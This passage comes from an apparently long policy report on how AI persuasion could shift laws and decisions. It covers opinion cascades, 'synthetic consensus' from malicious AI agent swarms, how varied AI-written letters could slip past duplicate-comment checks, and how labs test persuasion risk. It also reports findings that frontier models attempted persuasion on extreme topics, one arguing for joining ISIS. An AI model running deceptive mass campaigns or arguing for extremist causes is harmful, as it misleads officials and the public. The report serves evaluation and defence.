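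The researchers estimated that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 indirectly, among users' friends. The indirect figure is less certain because it comes from multiplying a tiny effect per friendship by a very large number of friendships. Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, and *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) again found that voting increased. The paper notes that such messages usually have smaller effects in high-stakes elections, when many other groups are already urging people to vote.

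Turnout can decide who makes the laws, so the Facebook experiments are more directly relevant to policy than the studies of songs or comments. But their message was nonpartisan, and extra votes spread across both parties may not change who wins. The Tea Party rallies discussed earlier may show the same kind of amplification affecting votes in Congress, though press coverage could also explain that result.

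### AI swarms and false consensus

In all of these examples, people respond to what others appear to be doing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026) that AI can fake those appearances. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's responses, work across several platforms and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

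The main danger, in this argument, is "synthetic consensus". A swarm could promote the same view in communities that seem unrelated, so that each reader sees apparently independent people agreeing. Such agreement would be persuasive if the people really were independent. If ten independent people who are each right 60% of the time agree on a question that started at even odds, the odds that they are right are about 58 to 1. If one person with the same accuracy controls all ten accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. A reader who mistakes the second situation for the first will be far too confident.

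Schroeder and colleagues also describe AI swarms that could harass a politician with thousands of tailored messages. If the politician left public life, policy could change without any shift in public opinion.

The paper argues that these harms could happen, depending on how platforms are designed and governed. Its main historical example is Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human-run accounts, and add that the operation may also have aimed to spread distrust.

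AI can make fake accounts cheaper and more convincing, but that alone won't get them seen by the other 99% of users. A swarm of these accounts that joined ordinary communities might reach those users. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a swarm can do this and then change opinions or policy.

Swarms could also make themselves less useful. If AI-written posts fill users' feeds, people may pay more attention to verified accounts and people who are already famous. That would reduce the value of a fake crowd relative to a real endorsement from a politician. Platforms have mixed incentives, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, but too many could drive real users away.

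### Cheaper persuasion before a vote

Small shifts in opinion can also matter without a cascade when a decision depends on a majority. If 49.8% of voters support a measure in a referendum, a shift of half a percentage point is enough to pass it. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what a ruling elite would do if AI made such shifts cheap.

The model has two possible policies, and the one with majority support becomes law. Chance determines which policy the elite wants in each period. Before the decision, the elite can pay to change the share of the public that supports each policy, and larger shifts cost disproportionately more.

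Suppose the elite values its preferred policy at 1 unit, and shifting a share x of the public costs 100x². Moving 10% of people then costs 1 unit, so the elite won't pay for a larger shift. If 65% of the public opposes its policy, the elite needs to move 15% and gives up. Now suppose AI cuts the cost by three quarters, to 25x². Moving 15% then costs 0.56 units, so the elite pays for it and gets the policy.

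In the model, when there is a single elite, opinion never moves away from an even split and often moves towards one. An elite that may want the opposite policy next year benefits from a divided public, because it can get either policy by persuading very few people. When persuasion is cheaper, opinion reaches an even split faster.

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy and takes turns in power with the first. An even split is now risky for whoever governs, because the rival can easily reverse the policy. The governing elite may therefore build a majority just large enough that reversing it isn't worth the cost to the rival. With the numbers above, that majority is 60% at the old price of persuasion and 70% at the new one. If persuasion becomes cheap enough, no majority is large enough to deter the rival. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, high costs can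 preserve a broad consensus, while low costs push opinion towards an even split.

Polarisation here means that the public is evenly divided, which could happen without people becoming more extreme or hostile. The model is useful for showing that cheaper persuasion can change what politicians try to do, even before it changes any law. But it assumes that an elite can buy any shift in opinion if it pays enough, and that policy always follows the majority. Neither is generally true, because voters may resist or ignore a campaign and legislators in safe seats can ignore voters. Even in the version with two elites, only the one in power can campaign, so the model doesn't describe two sides trying to persuade the public at the same time.

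### Why most campaigns don't snowball

Most contested decisions attract campaigns on both sides, and their effects can cancel out. In a cascade, however, a small early lead can settle the result. Suppose two equally good campaigns race to make their side look popular, and the quicker one wins. Over many decisions, each side wins half the time, so neither gains on average, even though the race may have determined every outcome. Opponents can also stop an information cascade by publishing contrary evidence or exposing the fakes.

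People also discount endorsements when they suspect that some are fake. Return to the town with an unfavourable study of leaf blowers, and suppose it sees only endorsements of the ban online. A genuine account endorses the ban 70% of the time if it is good and 30% if it is bad, while a fake one always endorses it. If the town believes that a share q of accounts are fake, each endorsement multiplies the odds that the ban is good by

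[q + 0.7(1 − q)] / [q + 0.3(1 − q)]

The town's own study reduces those odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33.

| Share of accounts the town believes are fake | Endorsements needed to outweigh its own study |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 21 |
| 99% | 211 |

Software can easily produce 211 endorsements, so a sponsor could still win if the town didn't notice the number of fakes growing. A town that suspected one operator was behind many accounts would discount them much more heavily than in the table. Genuine endorsements would lose influence too, as with letters to legislators.

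Most chains of influence probably end early. If each person who shares a claim leads an average of 0.5 others to repeat it, the average chain has two people, including the original poster. At a rate of 0.9, the average chain has ten people. The claim can keep spreading until it runs out of new people only if the rate is above 1. Even at a rate of 1.5, about 42% of chains die out by chance if the number of people each person leads to repeat the claim follows a Poisson distribution.

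A campaign with 1,000 fake accounts can start 1,000 chains, so it matters much less if some die out early by chance. But if each post leads to an average of 0.5 further posts, those accounts still produce only about 1,000 additional posts by real people. AI makes it easy to start many chains, but to make one self-sustaining, a campaign must also make people more likely to pass the message on. In the news experiments by King and colleagues, the extra discussion had faded by the sixth day.

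Chance differences in who turns up can just as easily stop Granovetter's riot. If 100 people arrive at random from a city with the same even spread of thresholds, there is about a 50% chance that nobody riots or only one person does. This happens when nobody has a threshold of 0, or when exactly one person does and nobody has a threshold of 1.

Famous cascades make cascades seem more common than they are, because historians and journalists choose them after they have succeeded. Studying only successes can also mislead researchers about what causes them. Suppose 1,000 groups campaign against local hazards and ten win national laws. Eight of the ten had a determined leader and frightening pictures, but so did 792 of the 990 that failed, which is also 80%. A researcher who studied only the ten winners could wrongly credit their success to these features. Kuran makes a related point about revolutions,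 which expose so many hidden grievances that almost any explanation seems to fit afterwards.

### Small averages and rare large outcomes

Cascades make average effects hard to measure because they tend to be all or nothing. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulation with fixed thresholds, average participation was 25%, but few groups were anywhere near that figure. Nearly everyone joined in some groups and hardly anyone in the others, so the standard deviation between groups was 42 percentage points. To estimate the average to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about

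(1.96 × 42 / 5)² ≈ 271 groups

If each person had instead decided independently, with a 25% chance of joining, three groups of 100 would have been enough.

Adding people to each group doesn't solve the problem. Salganik and colleagues needed more than 14,000 participants but could compare only eight social worlds in each experiment. A survey experiment with 14,000 people in one country would contain only one social world, and a cascade could spread to the control group too.

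Rare cascades are also easy to miss. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance in each town of starting a cascade that raises support for a policy by 30 points, and otherwise has no effect. Its average effect is 0.3 points. Researchers who run the campaign in 50 towns have a 61% chance of seeing no cascade, and might then reasonably report no effect. But seeing none in 50 towns is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%. They would need about 300 towns to have a 95% chance of seeing even one cascade.

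A cascade that follows a campaign may not have been caused by it, since cascades also start without campaigns. If a campaign raises the share of towns that have a cascade from 1% to 2%, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 towns per group, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for bills.

Small effects everywhere can change more laws than a large effect in one town. Imagine 100 towns with support for a policy spread evenly between 30% and 70%, each of which adopts it if support exceeds 50%. A campaign that adds 0.3 points everywhere leads an average of 0.75 more towns to adopt the policy, because a few towns may be just short of a majority. A campaign that adds 30 points in one random town leads to an average of only 0.5 more adoptions, because half the time that town already had a majority. The comparison reverses if support is 35% in every town. Adding 0.3 points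 everywhere then changes no laws, while adding 30 points in one town changes the law there.

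## What should evaluations of AI persuasion risk measure?

A company deciding whether to release a new AI model needs a test it can finish in weeks, so it can't first try the model in hundreds of towns to see whether any laws change. The main tests in use measure what people believe after talking with a model, what they do in the next few minutes, or only how the model behaves. None measures effects on institutions.

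### What companies and governments test now

Google has published the most detailed test. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it checks for before releasing a model. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. The change must happen while people interact with the model and must make severe harm more likely than it would be without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

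Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied its framework. Researchers recruited 610 people in the UK and, as in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, compared a persuasive model with a set of cards. The model could also use a list of manipulative techniques. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but not detectably more than the previous model did. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the threshold.

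This test measures belief and behaviour. The report lists damage to democracy among the possible harms of manipulation, but the experiment does not measure it. With 421 people in one group and 189 in the other, researchers can reliably detect a difference in petition signing only if it is at least about 12 percentage points, assuming roughly half the participants sign. That is adequate for a threshold of "substantial" change, but a much smaller effect could matter politically if a model has millions of users.

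Akbulut and colleagues, who extended the test to three countries, acknowledge that testing one-to-one conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups and societies. They also did not test the model as a tool for writing campaign material. The wood-stove campaign in the first section would fall outside the test, because no board member talks with the model and nobody changes their mind about the rule. Google still checks for manipulation, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on it.

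In April 2025, OpenAI took the opposite approach and removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, which had covered it since the first version. The framework sets a high bar for severity and leaves lesser harms to other safeguards. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. The new approach doesn't tie a model's release to any measure of how persuasive it is, but investigations of misuse can uncover real campaigns, which no laboratory test can do.

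xAI's test doesn't involve people at all. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company explains that it worries about large-scale disinformation, but it measures manipulation with a word game. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model's persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a model could be bad at this game and good at arguing about taxes.

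Some outside researchers measure whether a model will try to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, introduced such a test and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro would argue for joining the terrorist group ISIS when prompted. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, four leading models attempted persuasion on controversial and conspiratorial topics nearly every time. GPT and Claude models later improved, while Gemini got worse. Willingness matters because a model that refuses to help is useless to a campaign, however persuasive it could be. But on ordinary policy questions, refusing would also block lawful advocacy.

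The other main efforts also focus on individuals. A 2024 Anthropic study measured how much people's agreement with a claim changed after they read a model's argument for it. Anthropic's more recent reports on the midterms counted conversations about elections, a measure of reach. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute worked on the British study of 76,977 people, which measured agreement with political statements.

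Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A company's belief test can't show whether a campaign has harmed anyone beyond the people who talked with the model.

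### Manipulative language and successful persuasion

Counting manipulative messages is cheaper than recruiting thousands of people, and would be a useful substitute if the count predicted success. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether it does on public policy topics, using a language model to search the transcripts for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one technique in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a goal and an instruction not to deceive.

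The more manipulative version was not detectably better at changing beliefs or getting people to act on these topics. In conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt, people were less likely to move toward the model's position. Casting other people as enemies was associated with more belief change. These are correlations, and a model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting. Still, a developer that trains a model to stop using such techniques can't assume the model has become less persuasive.

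Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test on British volunteers alone, like the one in Google's November 2025 report, may therefore be a poor guide to a model's effects elsewhere. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

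### The dispute over how serious the risk is

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI models have become very persuasive but argues that using this ability to gain real-world influence may be harder. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, and the misinformation researcher Sacha Altay are among the sceptics who think limited demand and reach keep the harm small. People have limited time and rarely look for political material, even though software can produce unlimited amounts of it.

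The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is good evidence for this view. Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. The Meta advertisement that offered people a dollar to talk with a political chatbot is also good evidence, because fewer than 1% of those who saw it took up the offer.

Other researchers worry more about scale and cost than about the average conversation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* raises the possibility that political actors could target hundreds of thousands of social media users at low cost. Sceptics reply that a message sent to that many people may still go unread.

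That reply is less convincing for messages to officials. A legislator's staff have to open the mail, so a campaign can reach the office without competing for people's spare time. In Bergan's New Hampshire experiment, about three emails per legislator seemed to change votes, though the estimate is probably too high. In Southern California, the air-quality rules would have passed if two votes had gone the other way. Neither case shows that an AI campaign changed a decision, and officials who know that letters are easy to produce may ignore them.

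AI's low cost could also affect policy without making any campaign more persuasive. Suppose a manufacturer would gain $2 million if a regulator dropped a rule, and a letter campaign has a 1% chance of achieving this. The campaign is worth $20,000 on average. The manufacturer won't run it if human writers cost $50,000, but will if software does the same work for $5,000. If 100 manufacturers in the same position run campaigns, regulators will drop one extra rule on average. A test comparing AI-written letters with human-written ones would find no difference, because the letters are equally persuasive.

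Opponents can use the same software, which may offset some of the effect. Whether they do depends on who is affected. If dropping the rule costs 400,000 residents $5 each, they lose as much in total as the manufacturer gains, but hardly any of them has a reason to organise. The software might help them more than the manufacturer if the effort of writing was what kept them silent, but not if they had never heard of the rule.

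The two sides are therefore partly discussing different things. The sceptics' evidence is mostly about persuading voters, and it is fairly strong there. It is much less informative about obscure decisions by small bodies, where the members are easy to reach, few people are watching and one or two votes can change the outcome.

Google's approach falls between these positions. It treats manipulation as a possible severe risk, but argues against costly measures to protect models capable of it from theft, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Those defences work only if somebody notices a manipulation campaign, which can be difficult. When the Southern California agency tried to check 172 of its commenters, five replied.

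### Measuring each link in the chain

Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of downstream impacts separately from the evaluation of AI systems. For persuasion, this would mean measuring what happens between a model's output and an institution's decision. Six links cover most of the routes described earlier:

| Link | What to measure | Who has the data | How often |
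|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of the intended audience who saw the message or discussed the subject with a chatbot | AI companies and social media platforms | Weekly |
| Acceptance | Difference in attitudes between people randomly assigned to the message and a control group | AI companies and academics | At each major model release, with a follow-up a month later |
| Action | Completed petitions, letters and donations, and official turnout records | Campaign software companies, officials' offices and election authorities | During each campaign or after each election |
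| Perceived opinion | Gap between officials' estimates of public support and a proper survey | Researchers who survey both groups | Yearly, and before important votes |
| Attention | News stories, legislators' questions and hearings, without the campaign's own material | News archives and legislatures | Weekly for news, monthly for legislatures |
| Decision | Votes, rule texts and budgets, compared with similar places that had no campaign | Public records | After each decision, though a reliable average may take years |

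A laboratory can measure acceptance without outside help, which helps explain why most evaluations measure nothing else. Measuring the other links requires data from organisations that have little reason to share it. A campaign software company knows how many letters it sent and whether the people named as senders saw them first, but publishing this could embarrass its clients.

Some measures are also awkward to collect because legislators may not want to reveal that they have misjudged their constituents. Researchers could reduce this reluctance by publishing only averages or by surveying recently retired members and staff, although these respondents would no longer be reading constituent mail.

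Not every campaign uses every link. One that mobilises existing supporters doesn't need acceptance, and one that targets a scheduled vote doesn't need to get the issue onto the agenda. An evaluator should first write down which links a campaign would use, and then measure those.

### One campaign by two routes

Suppose a delivery company wants a city to lift its ban on night-time lorry deliveries. The city has 500,000 adults, and the council has no plans to discuss the ban. The company advertises a chatbot that argues against the ban, hoping residents will change their minds and write to the council. All the values below are invented.

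| Link | Low value | High value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: adults who talk with the chatbot | 0.5% | 10% | 20 |
| Acceptance: share of them whom it turns against the ban | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Action: share of those who then write to the council | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Perceived opinion: chance, per letter, that councillors conclude most residents oppose the ban | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5 |
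| Attention: chance that the council then schedules a vote | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Decision: chance that the council then lifts the ban | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| **Chance that the campaign lifts the ban** | **0.0001%** | **5%** | **50,000** |

With the low values, 2,500 people talk with the chatbot, 100 turn against the ban and one writes to the council. With the high values, 50,000 people talk with it, 4,000 turn against the ban and 400 write. Those 400 letters have a 40% chance of convincing the councillors that residents oppose the ban. Multiplying that by the probabilities of the last two links gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or a 5% chance that the council lifts the ban. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every letter has the same effect and that the council would never have lifted the ban otherwise.

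Laboratories study acceptance more than any other link, but in this example it contributes the least uncertainty. If a perfect experiment showed that acceptance was exactly 6%, the high estimate would still be 25,000 times the low one. If the company's advertising data showed the exact reach instead, the ratio would fall to 2,500.

The six links are unlikely to all be at their lowest values or all at their highest, so the realistic range is narrower than the table suggests. But the comparison between links still holds. If the uncertainties are independent and each range is equally likely to contain its true value, reach accounts for about 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the result, and acceptance for about 2%.

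Now suppose the company doesn't try to persuade residents. Instead, it asks 5,000 shopkeepers and other customers who already want the ban lifted to press a button that sends the council a letter written by software. Between 2% and 10% do, which produces 100 to 500 letters. If the last three links have the same values as before, the chance of success is between 0.01% and 6.25%.

The high estimate is close to the first campaign's, but the low estimate is 100 times higher than the first campaign's. The calculation no longer includes reach or acceptance among voters, so a test of how well the model argues with the public would not help estimate the result.

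The AI would instead contribute by increasing the effect of each letter. Suppose each identical letter has a 0.02% chance of changing councillors' view of public opinion, because they recognise the letters as a campaign, while each differently worded letter has the full 0.1% chance. Five hundred identical letters would then have a 10% chance of changing their view, and 500 different ones would have a 50% chance. An evaluator would need to measure that difference to find out what AI added.

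A model's persuasiveness could matter a great deal if the company used it on the councillors. If an undecided councillor with the deciding vote asks a chatbot about lorry noise, the answer is certain to reach them, and whether they accept it may decide the outcome. This is a reason to keep testing persuasion, but on policymakers as well as online volunteers.

### What a laboratory can test before release

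Before releasing a model, a company can measure effects beyond belief change without experimenting on real officials. It could recruit former legislative staff and give each a mock inbox of letters about an invented bill. Half the inboxes would contain only ordinary letters, and the other half would also contain letters the model wrote arguing for one side. Each participant would then estimate what share of the district supports the bill.

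If these estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting an 8-point shift requires

n = 2 × 7.84 × 20² / 8² = 98

people in each group. That is a small study by the standards of this field. Its results would still be a surrogate outcome, because a former aide with a mock inbox has no job to lose by misjudging the district. But perceived opinion is closer to an official's decision than a volunteer's view of the bill is.

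The company could also ask the model for 1,000 letters making the same argument and run them through the kind of software that agencies use to group near-identical comments. If the software sorts them into five groups, an agency would probably recognise the campaign. If it sorts them into 900 groups, the agency might treat the letters as 900 separate comments. This test needs no participants, so the company could repeat it for every model.

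To test briefings, researchers could give each policy staffer a summary of an unfamiliar proposal and ask them to recommend whether to adopt it. Some summaries would be balanced, and others would be accurate but leave out the main costs. The researchers would then compare the two groups' recommendations and check whether participants noticed the omission. Like Velez and colleagues' study of covert persuasion, this would test a threat that a search for false statements would miss.

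Tests for severe risks should use a model at its most capable, with the persuasion filters and special training that Hackenburg and colleagues found effective. They should also compare the model with a human. If a skilled copywriter with a normal budget shifts the mock inbox results as much as the model does, what remains to be measured is how much cheaper the model is.

Laboratories can't measure reach, attention or decisions in advance, since these depend on who uses the model, what else is in the news and how opponents respond. But they can publish a range for each, as in the delivery example, and say which of them would change their own decision to release the model.

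### What to monitor afterwards

Once a model is in use, agencies can ask the people named on comments whether they sent them. The response rate may matter more than the number of people contacted. Suppose an agency picks 400 comments at random, hears back from 300 of the people named, and 30 of those deny sending anything. Among those who replied, the share of false comments is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.6% to 13.4%. But the share in the full sample could be anywhere from 7.5%, if the other 100 people all sent their comments, to 32.5%, if none of them did.

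An agency could narrow that range by following up with commenters by phone and post, or by asking them to confirm an email address when they submit. It should do this before it decides on the rule, because finding out a year later that a third of the comments were false would help researchers but might be too late to change the rule.

AI companies can see things that agencies can't, such as one customer requesting thousands of letters to the same council. They could publish how often this happens and which kinds of institution are targeted, without releasing anyone's conversations. Google's framework already provides for monitoring after release and for updating risk assessments in response to incidents. For this to help here, incidents would have to include campaigns in which only the sponsor talked with the model.

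Company data has a large gap, however, because a sponsor can download a freely available model and run it on its own computers, where no AI company keeps records. Checking senders works regardless of which model, if any, wrote the letters.

Incident reports could connect these sources. A useful report would list the institution, the decision, the campaign's sponsor, the number of messages, the dates they arrived, and how many senders the agency checked. It would also record how officials voted and what similar institutions decided without such a campaign. Most reports would not show that the campaign changed anything, but a few hundred would let researchers make comparisons that a single case like Southern California doesn't allow.

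Reports of deceptive campaigns can rise because agencies get better at detecting them, even if the number of campaigns stays the same. If there are 100 campaigns a year and agencies catch 30% of them instead of 10%, reports will triple. Random checks of comments on all kinds of decisions, including uncontroversial ones, would give a better idea of the trend.

### When influence is legitimate

An evaluation that counted every policy effect as a harm would class much of ordinary politics as harmful. A tenants' group might use a chatbot to turn members' complaints about damp into a clear, accurate comment on a housing regulation, and the regulator might improve the rule because of it. That would be a policy effect, and probably a good one. Disabled people, people writing in a second language, and groups without lawyers may gain most from this kind of help.

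Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar distinction and describe two kinds of harm from manipulation. In their view, manipulation always does some harm because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves. It may also have a harmful outcome if it succeeds and the resulting belief or action is against the person's interests.

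The second kind of harm is hard to apply to laws. A poor investment can be clearly bad for the person who makes it, but a ban on night-time deliveries helps people who live on main roads and costs shopkeepers money. Whether lifting the ban is harmful depends on how much weight each group deserves, which is for the council to decide. If an AI company or a government agency counted policy effects as harms, it would have to decide which policies were bad. A government could also use the same measure to treat successful criticism as an attack.

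Evaluators can judge a campaign's methods separately from its effect. Forging 10,000 letters to a council is wrong even if the council ignores them, while an honest campaign does nothing wrong by changing the result of a vote. The effect still matters to an agency with limited staff, because a forged campaign that could change a vote deserves more attention than one that nobody reads.

Inventing constituents, using people's names without permission and citing studies that don't exist are deceptive, with or without AI. The delivery company's second campaign is harder to classify. The shopkeepers are real, they agree with the letters and they chose to send them. Advocacy groups have organised such letters for decades. But if software words each letter differently to hide the organiser, councillors may think hundreds of people wrote independently.

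Disclosure would remove most of that problem. If each letter said that the company had organised it and that software had written it, the council could still count the shopkeepers as opponents of the ban without mistaking them for a spontaneous movement. OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning and lobbying avoid the need to judge individual campaigns, but they could also affect the tenants' group, depending on how OpenAI applies them. A rule about honesty would be fairer to that group, though someone would have to check who the senders are and what they agreed to in order to enforce it.
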